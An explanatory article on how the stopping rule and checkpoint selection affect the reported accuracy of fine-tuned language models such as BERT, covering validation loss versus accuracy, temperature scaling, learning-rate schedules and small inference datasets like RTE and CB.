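# Early stopping or a fixed number of epochs: how the stopping rule changes the reported accuracy of fine-tuned language models

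## What has to be decided when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on labelled examples of one task. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into output, come from a long first round of training on unlabelled text. Fine-tuning adjusts them until the model can, for instance, sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Whoever runs it has to decide when to stop training and which saved version of the model to test. Some people stop when a measure on held-out data stops improving, while others train for a number of passes through the data set beforehand. The two rules can give different accuracies from the same model and data, and on small datasets it is hard to tell that difference from chance.

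### How fine-tuning works

Many of the experiments on this question use BERT, which Google released in 2018. It is far smaller than current models, but like most of them it is a transformer, a type of neural network, and people fine-tune it in much the same way. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some of the words and training the network to fill them in. To turn it into a classifier, they put a special marker at the start of every input, took the vector that the last layer computes at that marker, and multiplied it by a new matrix of weights. This matrix, the output layer, has one row for each possible label. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one.

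The output layer starts from random weights and the rest of the model from its pretrained weights, and training then changes all of them. In the larger version of BERT, the output layer takes a vector of 1,024 entries, so a task with two labels adds 2,048 new weights to about 340 million pretrained ones. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, put that share at 0.0006%. Even so, on a small dataset, different random starting values for these weights or a different order of training examples can change the final accuracy by several points.

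The training program repeatedly takes a batch of examples, typically 16 or 32, computes how far the model's probabilities are from the correct labels, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each change is called an update, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. With 2,490 training examples and batches of 16, one epoch takes 156 updates and three epochs take 468. During training, the program can also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

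The experimenter trains the model on only part of the labelled data and holds out a validation set, which many papers call the development or "dev" set, for making choices such as when to stop. A test set should be used only to measure the model that those choices produced.

### Loss and accuracy

Two measures of a classifier come up throughout. Cross-entropy loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct label:

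$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$, and $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. An example adds 0.01 to the sum if the correct label gets a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gets 0.5, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most.

Accuracy is the share of examples whose most probable label is the correct one:

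$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k p_i(k) = y_i\right]$$

Accuracy scores each example 1 if the model's top label is right and 0 if it is wrong. With two labels, a probability of 0.51 for the correct one counts the same as 0.99. Training minimizes the loss instead, because a tiny change in the weights nearly always changes the loss but usually leaves accuracy unchanged. Papers mostly report accuracy, but the two can move in opposite directions on the same validation set, so anyone setting a stopping rule has to choose which one to follow.

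### Three decisions that papers often merge

Deciding when to stop involves three separate choices: the planned length of the run, whether anything may end it early, and which checkpoint to keep.

The planned length of a run affects it from the first update, because the learning rate, which scales each update, usually follows a schedule that spans the whole planned run. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, raised the learning rate over the first tenth of each run and then lowered it linearly to zero. They planned some runs for 3 epochs and others for 20. At the end of epoch 3, the learning rate is zero in a 3-epoch run but still about 94% of its peak in a 20-epoch run, so stopping the longer run at that point is not equivalent to planning a 3-epoch run.

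A model can be fine-tuned for a fixed number of epochs or with early stopping, which can end the run sooner. With early stopping, the program checks a validation measure at intervals and ends the run once a set number of checks, called the patience, has passed without improvement.

The remaining decision is which checkpoint to use, and a fixed training length doesn't settle it, because an earlier checkpoint may be better than the last. In its guide to tuning neural networks, Google recommends training for a fixed number of steps, saving checkpoints along the way and picking the best afterwards, which usually makes early stopping unnecessary. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* also uses the position of the best checkpoint to correct the planned length. If the best checkpoint always falls in the first tenth of training, the planned run is far too long, and if it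 keeps falling in the last quarter, longer training may help.

| Practice | Planned length | Can the run end sooner? | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, last checkpoint | Set in advance | No | The last |
| Fixed budget, best checkpoint | Set in advance | No | The best on the validation set |
| Early stopping, best restored | An upper limit | Yes, when patience runs out | The best on the validation set |
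| Early stopping, nothing restored | An upper limit | Yes, when patience runs out | The last, usually some way past the best |

The names in use do not match the table's categories. In Lightning AI's *Deep Learning Fundamentals*, a course for programmers, "early stopping" means training a model for the usual number of epochs and keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, though the teachers add that nothing actually stops early. In the table, this is a fixed budget with the best checkpoint.

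The description "fine-tuned for three epochs" is just as loose, because it doesn't specify which checkpoints were evaluated. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs on all the tasks of their main benchmark, and Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, followed them in adopting a "three-epoch training limit". According to Dodge and colleagues, people who follow this recipe commonly evaluate either after each epoch or once at the end. To measure how this choice affects the score, Dodge and colleagues trained every model for three epochs and scored the runs in three ways: on the last checkpoint only, on the best of the three epoch ends, and on the best of about thirty checkpoints, ten per epoch. More frequent evaluation raised the expected validation score and reduced the spread between runs. Some of the gain is surely an artefact, since the maximum of thirty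 noisy numbers tends to exceed the maximum of three, and the same examples were used both to choose the best checkpoint and to score it.

Anyone who fine-tunes a model several times must also decide how to choose among the runs. Devlin and colleagues found the larger BERT unstable on small datasets, so they restarted fine-tuning several times, each time with a new output layer and data order, and took the model that did best on the validation set. Phang and colleagues did this with 20 restarts per experiment on the smaller datasets. Mosbach and colleagues, by contrast, judged each run by its accuracy at the end of training and reported the mean, spread and maximum.

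### The other "early stopping"

Dodge and colleagues have "early stopping" in their subtitle and mean something else by it, as they explain in a footnote. Their procedure starts $t$ runs that differ only in random seed, trains each for a fraction $f$ of its planned length, keeps the $p$ runs with the best validation scores and drops the rest. If a full run takes $s$ updates, the total cost is

$$\bigl(tf + p(1-f)\bigr)\,s$$

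"Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models: Weight Initializations, Data Orders, and Early Stopping" tests ways to divide a fixed compute budget among runs. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled as paraphrases or not, the best use it found for a budget of 20 full runs was to start 41, pause them at 30% of training and continue only 11 (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). Those 11 train for the full three epochs, so a score reported with "early stopping" may come from a model that was not stopped early.

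In the search for good training settings, "early stopping" also commonly means abandoning unpromising trials. Guan, Zhang and colleagues studied which measure to use when deciding which trials to abandon. "Dropping weak runs early" is a clearer name for this practice, which saves computing time across many runs but doesn't help determine when a single good run has trained for long enough.

### Four small inference datasets

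The stopping rule matters most when data are scarce, and many scarce-data experiments use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) defines the usual three labels. A pair is an entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, a contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise does not determine whether it is true. For example, "Two teams are competing in a football match" entails "Two groups of people are playing football".

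That pair comes from their own dataset, SICK, which they built from captions of photographs and short videos. They simplified the captions, rewrote them to keep, reverse or scramble the meaning, and paired the results. Ten people judged each pair, and the majority judgment became the label. SICK is the largest and cleanest of the four datasets here, but it is a little predictable. One team in the 2014 competition found 86.4% of the contradictions just by looking for negative words.

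RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is the dataset that appears most often in work on unstable fine-tuning. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled it for *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks, from four earlier competitions that drew on news and Wikipedia. They merged the neutral and contradiction labels into one, "not entailment". For example, the premise "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" is paired with the hypothesis "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq", and the label is "not entailment".

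WNLI, from the same benchmark, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. In one example, someone sticks a pin through a carrot and pulls it out, and "it had a hole". The hypothesis that the carrot had a hole is labeled an entailment. Some sentences occur in both the training and the validation set with opposite labels, so a model that memorizes the training pairs gets the matching validation pairs wrong, and more training can push its accuracy below chance. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses validation results to decide when to stop training. Phang and colleagues gave up on the task and submitted the most common label for every pair, which is right 56.3% of the time on the validation set and 65.1% on the test set.

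CommitmentBank (CB) is one of the tasks in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the successor to the GLUE benchmark. Each text contains an embedded clause, and the task is to judge whether the writer or speaker is committed to its truth. In one example, a speaker asks whether "we are, setting a trend". The hypothesis is "they are setting a trend", and the correct answer is that one cannot tell.

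The dataset sizes below are those of the released files. The sizes for RTE and WNLI come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The size for CB comes from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and the size for SICK comes from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sick*.

| Dataset | Labels | Training | Validation | Test | Worth of one validation example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
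| RTE | 2 | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | 0.36 points |
| CB | 3 | 250 | 56 | 250 | 1.8 points |
| WNLI | 2 | 635 | 71 | 146 | 1.4 points |
| SICK | 3 | 4,439 | 495 | 4,906 | 0.20 points |

Papers sometimes give different sizes for the same dataset. *SuperGLUE* lists 57 validation examples for CB and 278 for RTE, one more than each set contains, and Mosbach and colleagues also give 278 for RTE. *SuperGLUE* also lists 300 test examples for RTE instead of 3,000. The extra validation example is harmless, but the wrong test size could mislead someone calculating how precise a test score is.

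The last column is 100 divided by the number of validation examples. On CB, accuracy can stay the same for many updates and then jump by nearly two points because the prediction for a single pair changed. Each pair in RTE is worth only 0.36 points, but a one-point difference between two checkpoints is still only about three pairs. The test sets of RTE and SICK are much larger than their validation sets. However, getting a test score for RTE requires uploading predictions to the benchmark's website, and many researchers, including Dodge, Mosbach and their colleagues, report validation accuracy instead.

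### Why two or three points matter

People who rerun a published experiment with the same model and data often get a different score, and this difference is called the reproducibility gap. The gap has been wide for the larger BERT fine-tuned on RTE for three epochs. Phang and colleagues reported 70.0% on the validation set, the best of their 20 restarts. Dodge and colleagues varied only the random seeds and got 77.3% from the best of 625 runs. Mosbach and colleagues used much the same settings with 25 seeds and scored each run at its end. Their best run reached 67.5%, and their average was 50.9%, below the 53% that always giving the same answer would score. The best score rises with more runs and with more evaluations within each run.

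By comparison, the differences between competing methods are small. Dodge and colleagues list published RTE scores of 83.4, 83.8, 86.6 and 89.2 for four systems that came after BERT, so neighbours in the ranking are between 0.4 and 2.8 points apart. If one team keeps the last checkpoint and another keeps the best of thirty, a resulting gap of two or three points could create or reverse such a ranking. A similar reversal happened on MRPC, where plain BERT, run with enough seeds, scored 91.4, ahead of three newer models with reported scores of 89.2, 90.9 and 90.9. The comparison favours BERT, because the newer models had not been run hundreds of times, and Dodge and colleagues expected them to improve as well if they were.

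Researchers had already questioned where improvements come from. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pretraining with more careful settings and found that it could match or beat every model published after it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, identified training for a small, fixed number of iterations as one cause of unstable fine-tuning results. When they corrected this and a fault in the usual optimization method, several recently proposed techniques helped considerably less. Because they changed more than one thing, training length explains only part of that effect. But even a partial effect could matter on small datasets, where a two-point gain amounts to five or six sentence pairs on RTE and one on CB.

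## Choosing what to watch: why validation loss and validation accuracy disagree

In many fine-tuning runs, validation loss falls for a few epochs and then rises, while validation accuracy levels off or rises slowly. Stopping on loss therefore keeps an earlier checkpoint than stopping on accuracy. The two metrics disagree because loss, unlike accuracy, depends on the model's confidence, which can change a lot late in training while its answers barely change.

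### Ten examples, two checkpoints

Take a classifier with two labels and a validation set of ten examples. An early checkpoint gets seven of them right and gives its chosen label a probability of 70% every time, whether the answer is right or wrong. A later checkpoint gets eight right, but its confidence is always 99%. Their average losses are

$$L_{\text{early}} = \frac{7(-\log 0.7) + 3(-\log 0.3)}{10} = 0.611$$

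$$L_{\text{later}} = \frac{8(-\log 0.99) + 2(-\log 0.01)}{10} = 0.929$$

By accuracy, the later checkpoint is ten points better. By loss, it is much worse.

| Checkpoint | Right | Confidence | Loss from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.611 |
| Later | 8 of 10 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.929 |
| Later, rescaled | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.500 |

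Nearly all of the later checkpoint's loss comes from two mistakes. It makes fewer mistakes than the early checkpoint, but each adds almost four times as much loss. If its confidence had been 90%, its loss would have been 0.545, and it would have been better on both measures. Above a confidence of about 94%, its loss is higher than the early checkpoint's.

The last row of the table shows the effect of temperature scaling, which divides all the scores that enter the softmax function by one number, the temperature $T$. This can't change which score is highest, so accuracy stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommended the method for correcting overconfident networks and chose $T$ by minimizing validation loss. In the example, the best $T$ for the later checkpoint is about 3.3. It lowers that checkpoint's confidence from 99% to 80%, which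 matches its accuracy, and lowers its loss to 0.500. Rescaling doesn't improve the early checkpoint, because its confidence and accuracy are both 70%. After the correction, the later checkpoint has both the lower loss and the higher accuracy.

### Why confidence keeps growing

The example assumed that the later checkpoint would be overconfident. Training tends to make a model overconfident once it gets nearly all of its training examples right.

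With two labels, let $m$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one. The answer is right if $m$ is positive, and the loss on that example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If all the scores are multiplied by three, the loss for a right answer with $m = 2$ falls from 0.127 to 0.002, while the loss for a wrong answer with $m = -2$ rises from 2.127 to 6.002. Scaling up the scores can lower the first loss by at most 0.127 but can raise the second without limit.

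Once the model makes no mistakes on the training set, every $m$ there is positive, so larger scores always lower the training loss. The model usually still makes some mistakes on the validation set, and each one adds more to the validation loss as the scores grow. Meanwhile, the model may correct a few borderline answers, which raises its accuracy but does little to offset the growing loss from the remaining mistakes.

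Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for a simple case. They studied a linear classifier, which has one vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$, on training data that some setting of the weights classifies perfectly. Under plain gradient descent with a small constant learning rate, the weights after $t$ updates are

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

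Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the maximum-margin solution, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, and $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows so much more slowly that it becomes negligible. The weights therefore converge to a fixed direction, which determines the answers, but their length keeps increasing, which makes the model more confident. Training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. If the final direction misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss eventually grows at least as fast as $\log t$. As the direction converges, the gap between the classes approaches its maximum at a rate of only $1/\log t$, so accuracy may still be rising long after the training loss has become tiny.

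Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The length of the weights in the last layer also doubled. The researchers concluded that people should use validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop. But their figures suggest that very long training has a modest benefit. Error had already reached 9.1% by epoch 400, and it fell only 0.2 points over the next 3,600 epochs. It also rose from 10.4% to 11.1% between epochs 100 and 200.

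The theorem applies only loosely to fine-tuning. It covers the last layer of a network if the layers below have stopped changing and their output separates the classes, but fine-tuning usually changes all the layers. It also describes what happens after a very large number of updates at a constant learning rate, whereas a typical fine-tuning run lasts a few epochs and ends with a learning rate near zero. People also usually fine-tune BERT with Adam or a variant of it, which adapt the step size for each weight, and Soudry and colleagues found that Adam reached zero training error with a solution that didn't maximize the margin. Confidence grows with any optimizer, since any method that drives the loss towards zero on such data has to enlarge the scores, but the reason to expect better accuracy from longer training is weaker with Adam.

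Guo and colleagues had described the same split a few months earlier. They trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 250. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately. The loss then rose again, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. They wrote that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". They also found that increasing weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, kept improving the match between confidence and accuracy well beyond the value that gave the best accuracy. This fits the account above, because weight decay limits how large the scores can become.

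Those networks are old, and newer ones are often less overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested the earlier claims on more recent models and found that the confidence of some model families stayed fairly reliable even on unfamiliar kinds of data. Many large models are pretrained with only one pass over the data, so they have little chance to become overconfident about memorized examples. Fine-tuning makes several passes over a small dataset, so the problem can return.

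Wrong labels in the training data make validation loss and validation accuracy disagree more. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that a model which has memorized a mislabeled example becomes confidently wrong about similar test examples, even while it is still learning useful patterns from the correct labels. They trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 with about 0%, 17% and 40% wrong labels. Test loss rose more sharply relative to test error as the share of wrong labels increased. The best temperature also increased from epoch to epoch, a direct sign of growing overconfidence.

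However, their noisiest dataset shows why a rise in loss shouldn't be ignored. With 40% of the labels wrong, test error was lowest at around epoch 5 of 100 and then rose for dozens of epochs. The model was overconfident, but it also gave more wrong answers. We can't distinguish these two problems from a rise in loss alone.

### Calibration error and refinement error

Statisticians separate the two by splitting the expected loss into two parts. Calibration error comes from probabilities that are too high or too low, and refinement error is what remains after correcting them as well as possible. Let $f(X)$ be the probabilities that the model gives for a random example $X$. Let $C$ be the true share of each label among all examples for which the model gives those same probabilities. For cross-entropy, the split is

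$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\bigr]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(C)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true shares of each label, and is zero when they match. The entropy $H(C)$ measures how mixed the labels are among examples that the model treats alike. It is zero if they all have the same label and highest if the labels are evenly split.

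Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved a result that makes refinement error easier to estimate:

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \; \text{expected loss of } g(f(X))$$

The minimum is over all functions $g$ that replace one set of probabilities with another. Such a function can turn every 99% into 80%, but it must give the same output for two examples if the model gave them identical probabilities. Refinement error is therefore the loss that remains after the best such replacement, and calibration error is the amount by which that replacement lowers the loss.

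If the shares in the ten-example case hold for each label in the long run, the early checkpoint has a calibration error of zero and a refinement error of 0.611. The later checkpoint has a calibration error of 0.429 and a refinement error of 0.500, which add up to its loss of 0.929. It separates the two labels better, and its loss is higher only because it is overconfident. Dividing its logits by a constant can remove that overconfidence.

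Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their minimums at different times. When Berta and colleagues tracked both during the training of an image classifier, total loss was lowest at a point where neither error was at its minimum. In image classifiers, calibration error tends to reach its minimum first, so a rule based on loss stops training before refinement error reaches its own. The order was reversed in their theoretical analysis of logistic regression when only a few input features were informative, though that analysis varied the strength of regularization instead of the number of epochs.

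### Stopping on the loss after temperature scaling

Berta and colleagues propose selecting the checkpoint with the lowest refinement error and correcting its calibration afterwards. With a finite validation set, trying every possible function $g$ would badly overfit, so they consider only temperature scaling, which has a single number to fit. At each evaluation, the program computes the model's scores $z_i$ on the validation set and finds

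$$L_{\text{TS}} = \min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathrm{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

The experimenter keeps the checkpoint with the lowest $L_{\text{TS}}$ and applies its temperature $T$ when using the model. Finding $T$ adds little computation because it is a search over one number and needs no further training. Ranjan and colleagues had already recommended tracking loss after temperature scaling, and the split into two errors explains why this might work.

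To test the proposal, Berta and colleagues trained two image networks, ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, ten times on each of three datasets. They held out 10% of the training images for validation, ran every network for 300 epochs, and then picked the best epoch by several measures. Despite the paper's title, no run ended early, so the experiment compares ways to select a checkpoint from a fixed budget. The table gives mean test loss and test accuracy for three of those measures, with temperature scaling applied to every selected checkpoint. The SVHN dataset consists of photographed house numbers.

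| Dataset and network | Chosen by loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161; 94.6% | 0.155; 95.1% | 0.154; 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123; 95.9% | 0.122; 96.4% | 0.120; 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015; 73.2% | 1.001; 73.1% | 0.983; 73.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798; 78.4% | 0.791; 78.6% | 0.771; 78.5% |
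| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120; 96.9% | 0.124; 96.9% | 0.119; 97.0% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109; 97.3% | 0.112; 97.3% | 0.109; 97.3% |

Choosing by loss after temperature scaling gave the lowest test loss, or tied for it, in all six rows. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. On CIFAR-10, choosing by plain loss lowered accuracy by about half a point. On the other two datasets, the three measures gave almost the same accuracy. For someone who reports only accuracy, these experiments are a mild argument against plain loss, but no reason to prefer loss after temperature scaling to accuracy.

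The second set of experiments used 196 tabular datasets with between 1,000 and 100,000 examples each. Berta and colleagues trained two neural networks and XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence. They averaged the results over five random splits of each dataset, and used the validation data to choose both the hyperparameters and the stopping point. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, the new measure lowered test loss in most cases. It also gave higher accuracy on average than choosing by plain loss, and sometimes higher accuracy than choosing by accuracy itself. Choosing by plain loss gave the earliest stopping points on average, while choosing by accuracy gave late ones.

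The results on the smaller datasets were very noisy, and the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 examples, which in these experiments meant a validation set of 1,600. The validation sets of the four inference datasets are all far smaller, from SICK's 495 examples down to CB's 56. Berta and colleagues warn that their measure can overfit a small validation set. In the extreme case, which could easily occur on CB, a checkpoint gets every validation example right. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the method makes the model completely certain of every answer. To prevent this, they mix in the uniform distribution with a weight of $1/(N+1)$, or 1/57 on CB.

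None of these experiments involved a language model. Berta and colleagues suggest that the method could help with fine-tuning large pretrained models, but they did not test this.

### What the curves look like for language models

In *StutterStigma-TR*, for example, Dölek and Sadeghzadeh (2026) fine-tuned a Turkish version of BERT to recognize posts on X that stigmatize people who stutter. In each run, they set aside a tenth of their 4,815 training posts (482) for validation. They trained for 20 epochs and measured loss and macro-F1 after each one. For each class, F1 combines the share of the posts assigned to it that belong there with the share of the class's posts that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the classes. Like accuracy, it depends only on the model's answers, not on how confident the model is in them.

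In the two-label version of the task, mean validation loss over three random seeds was lowest at epoch 4, while mean macro-F1 was highest at epoch 11. With three labels, loss was again lowest at epoch 4, and macro-F1 was highest at epoch 15. Early stopping based on loss would have ended training a fifth of the way through the full run or soon after. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh attributed the later rise in loss to the model's growing confidence in its predictions, and selected each run's checkpoint by macro-F1.

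The gap of seven or eleven epochs makes little difference to macro-F1, which stayed within a narrow range after the first few epochs. Which epoch scores highest on a nearly flat curve is partly luck, especially with 482 posts and three seeds. The curves show that loss was getting worse while the answers stayed about as good, but not that epoch 11 is reliably better than epoch 4.

Dölek and Sadeghzadeh also trained one of their models with two sets of regularization settings, using the same five seeds for both. With the first set, validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 1.4 on average and had risen by 2.061 by epoch 20. With the second, the minimum came at epoch 3.4 and the later rise was only 0.301. The settings they kept include label smoothing, which sets the training target slightly below complete certainty, so the model no longer benefits from enlarging its scores indefinitely. The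 best macro-F1 was almost the same with both sets, at 75.93% and 75.76%, but a rule based on loss would have stopped the runs at quite different points.

Others have treated a similar pattern as a reason to stop training. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh describe a tweet-classification experiment by Malik and colleagues in which validation loss fell to 0.25 at epoch 2 and rose to 0.38 by epoch 4. Malik and colleagues took this as a sign that further training could lead to overfitting. They may be right, but checking this requires the accuracy or F1 curve for the same epochs.

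Ranjan and colleagues included two language models in their experiments. When they fine-tuned BERT to classify Yelp reviews, temperature scaling greatly reduced the test loss, so much of that loss was calibration error. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on chat conversations, they combined temperature scaling with averaging the weights of several checkpoints, and the combined method did best with more epochs than the plain model. We can learn little from this about temperature scaling alone. Temperature scaling can't change which next word is most probable, so any improvement in the share of words predicted correctly must have come from the averaging.

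The same divergence occurs in pretraining when data are limited. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens of text. Its validation loss began to rise partway through training, but its scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. The model's answer on these tests is the option to which it assigns the highest probability, and the gap between the correct option and the others kept growing even after the loss on ordinary text began to rise. Pretraining differs from fine-tuning in many ways, but the explanation is the same as in the ten-example case.

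### The case for loss

There are still good reasons to watch loss, and the best of them concern small datasets. Accuracy on CB changes in such large steps that several checkpoints will often tie, but their losses still differ. Loss curves are usually smoother for the same reason, so trends are easier to distinguish from fluctuations.

Researchers who train small models from scratch sometimes rely on validation loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it as the main measure for comparing eight models of 150 million parameters, because scores on individual tasks vary so much at that size. All seven models with a lower loss than the baseline also had a higher average accuracy, but the rankings by loss and by accuracy matched only weakly. Loss is better suited to pretraining than to fine-tuning on RTE because pretraining loss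 is averaged over every token in a long text, while RTE loss is averaged over 277 pairs.

With so few examples, validation loss doesn't stay smooth. In the ten-example case, two mistakes account for 99% of the later checkpoint's loss. Once a model is very confident, its validation loss is roughly a count of its mistakes, weighted by the model's confidence in each. On a small validation set, a few examples can then determine whether the loss rises or falls. Loss is therefore most informative early in a run, while the predicted probabilities are still moderate.

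The Brier score is a possible compromise between validation loss and accuracy. It is the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so one mistake can add at most 2. In the ten-example case, it falls from 0.420 at the early checkpoint to 0.392 at the later one, so choosing by Brier score gives the later checkpoint, as choosing by accuracy does. In the image experiments of Berta and colleagues, choosing by Brier score gave about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 as choosing by loss after temperature scaling. They suggest it for people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch.

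Loss also matters when someone will use a model's probabilities and not just its answers. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a fine-tuned classifier that estimates which of eight language models would handle each request correctly, then weighs those estimates against the price of each model. If the probabilities are wrong, the system overpays or sends requests to models that fail. Its developers split each validation set in two, using one half to correct the probabilities and the other to compare checkpoints. This was practical with more than 9,700 validation examples, but the same split on CB would leave 28 examples in each half.

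Accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a checkpoint when a person can handle the cases the model is unsure about. Suppose one checkpoint gets eight of ten examples right, with 80% confidence in every prediction. Another gets seven right. It is almost certain about five examples, all correctly, and close to 50% confident on the other five. The second checkpoint is more useful here and has a lower loss, about 0.35 compared with 0.50, but a rule based on accuracy would discard it. In the tabular experiments of Berta and colleagues, checkpoints chosen by accuracy often had a high test loss even after temperature scaling.

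But this argument mostly supports using validation loss measured after temperature scaling, since anyone who needs good probabilities can usually correct them after training. Plain validation loss is the right measure when the model's probabilities will be used without correction.

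## Setting a fixed budget: epochs, updates and the learning-rate schedule

The experimenter has to set a fixed budget before the first update, because the learning-rate schedule spans the whole planned run.

With $N$ training examples, batches of $B$ and $E$ epochs, the total number of updates is

$$S = E\,\lceil N/B \rceil$$

In the usual schedule for BERT, the rising part, called the warm-up, lasts $W$ updates, often a tenth of $S$. With a peak of $\eta_{\max}$, the learning rate at update $t$ is

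$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/W & \text{if } t \le W \\ \eta_{\max}\,(S-t)/(S-W) & \text{if } t > W \end{cases}$$

### The arithmetic for RTE

With a batch size of 16, a three-epoch schedule for RTE has 468 updates, including about 47 warm-up updates, and a twenty-epoch schedule has 3,120, including 312 warm-up updates. The table shows the learning rate as a fraction of its peak.

| End of epoch | Update | Three-epoch plan | Twenty-epoch plan |
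|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | 312 | 37% | 100% |
| 3 | 468 | 0% | 94% |
| 10 | 1,560 | – | 56% |
| 20 | 3,120 | – | 0% |

The 94% is (3,120 − 468) / (3,120 − 312). The learning rates over the first 468 updates add up to the equivalent of 234 updates at the peak rate in the short run and about 308 in the long run. The short run's weights have also had time to settle, while each new batch still moves the long run's weights almost as far as it ever will. A poor score at epoch 3 of a twenty-epoch run is therefore no evidence against planning for three epochs.

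The effect of learning-rate decay depends on the peak rate. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, for one epoch on 5,000 examples. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and paired each constant-rate run with one whose learning rate fell along a cosine curve. At the peak rate that generally worked best, the decaying schedule reached a lower validation loss in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.045. At a tenth of that rate, the constant schedule reached the lower loss in all six, by an average of 0.018. At three times the best rate, the constant runs ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 above that of their own best checkpoint. A peak rate chosen for a full schedule may therefore be too high for a run that stops before the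 rate has decayed.

### Counting epochs or counting updates

Three epochs are 468 updates on RTE but 19,641 on QNLI, a dataset of about 105,000 examples from the same benchmark. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Mosbach and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on small datasets is unstable because a fixed number of epochs gives so few updates. People had long blamed the size of the datasets itself.

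To separate the two, they drew 1,000 training examples each from QNLI, MRPC and CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on each sample with 25 random seeds. With three epochs, or 189 updates, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. They then kept the 1,000 examples but made as many updates as three epochs on the full dataset would take, or about 11 passes for MRPC, 26 for CoLA and 314 for QNLI. The spread between runs fell almost to its level on the full datasets. One run failed on CoLA and none failed on MRPC or QNLI. Average scores remained lower than with the full data, as expected with fewer training examples.

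They repeated the test on SciTail, an inference dataset built from science questions, with similar results. Three epochs on all 23,596 training examples gave a mean accuracy of 95.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With only 1,000 examples, three epochs gave a mean of 69.8% and a standard deviation of 17.9 points, while 71 epochs gave a mean of 87.5% and a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The best of the 25 runs hardly changed, at 89.4% with three epochs and 89.1% with 71. The extra updates prevented bad runs but did not improve the best one, so a team that reports only its best run would have seen no benefit.

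This experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number of updates. Warm-up was always a tenth of the run, so it lasted about 19 updates in the short runs on 1,000 examples and nearly 2,000 in the longest QNLI runs. Some of the improvement may have come from the longer warm-up.

### Runs that never learn the task

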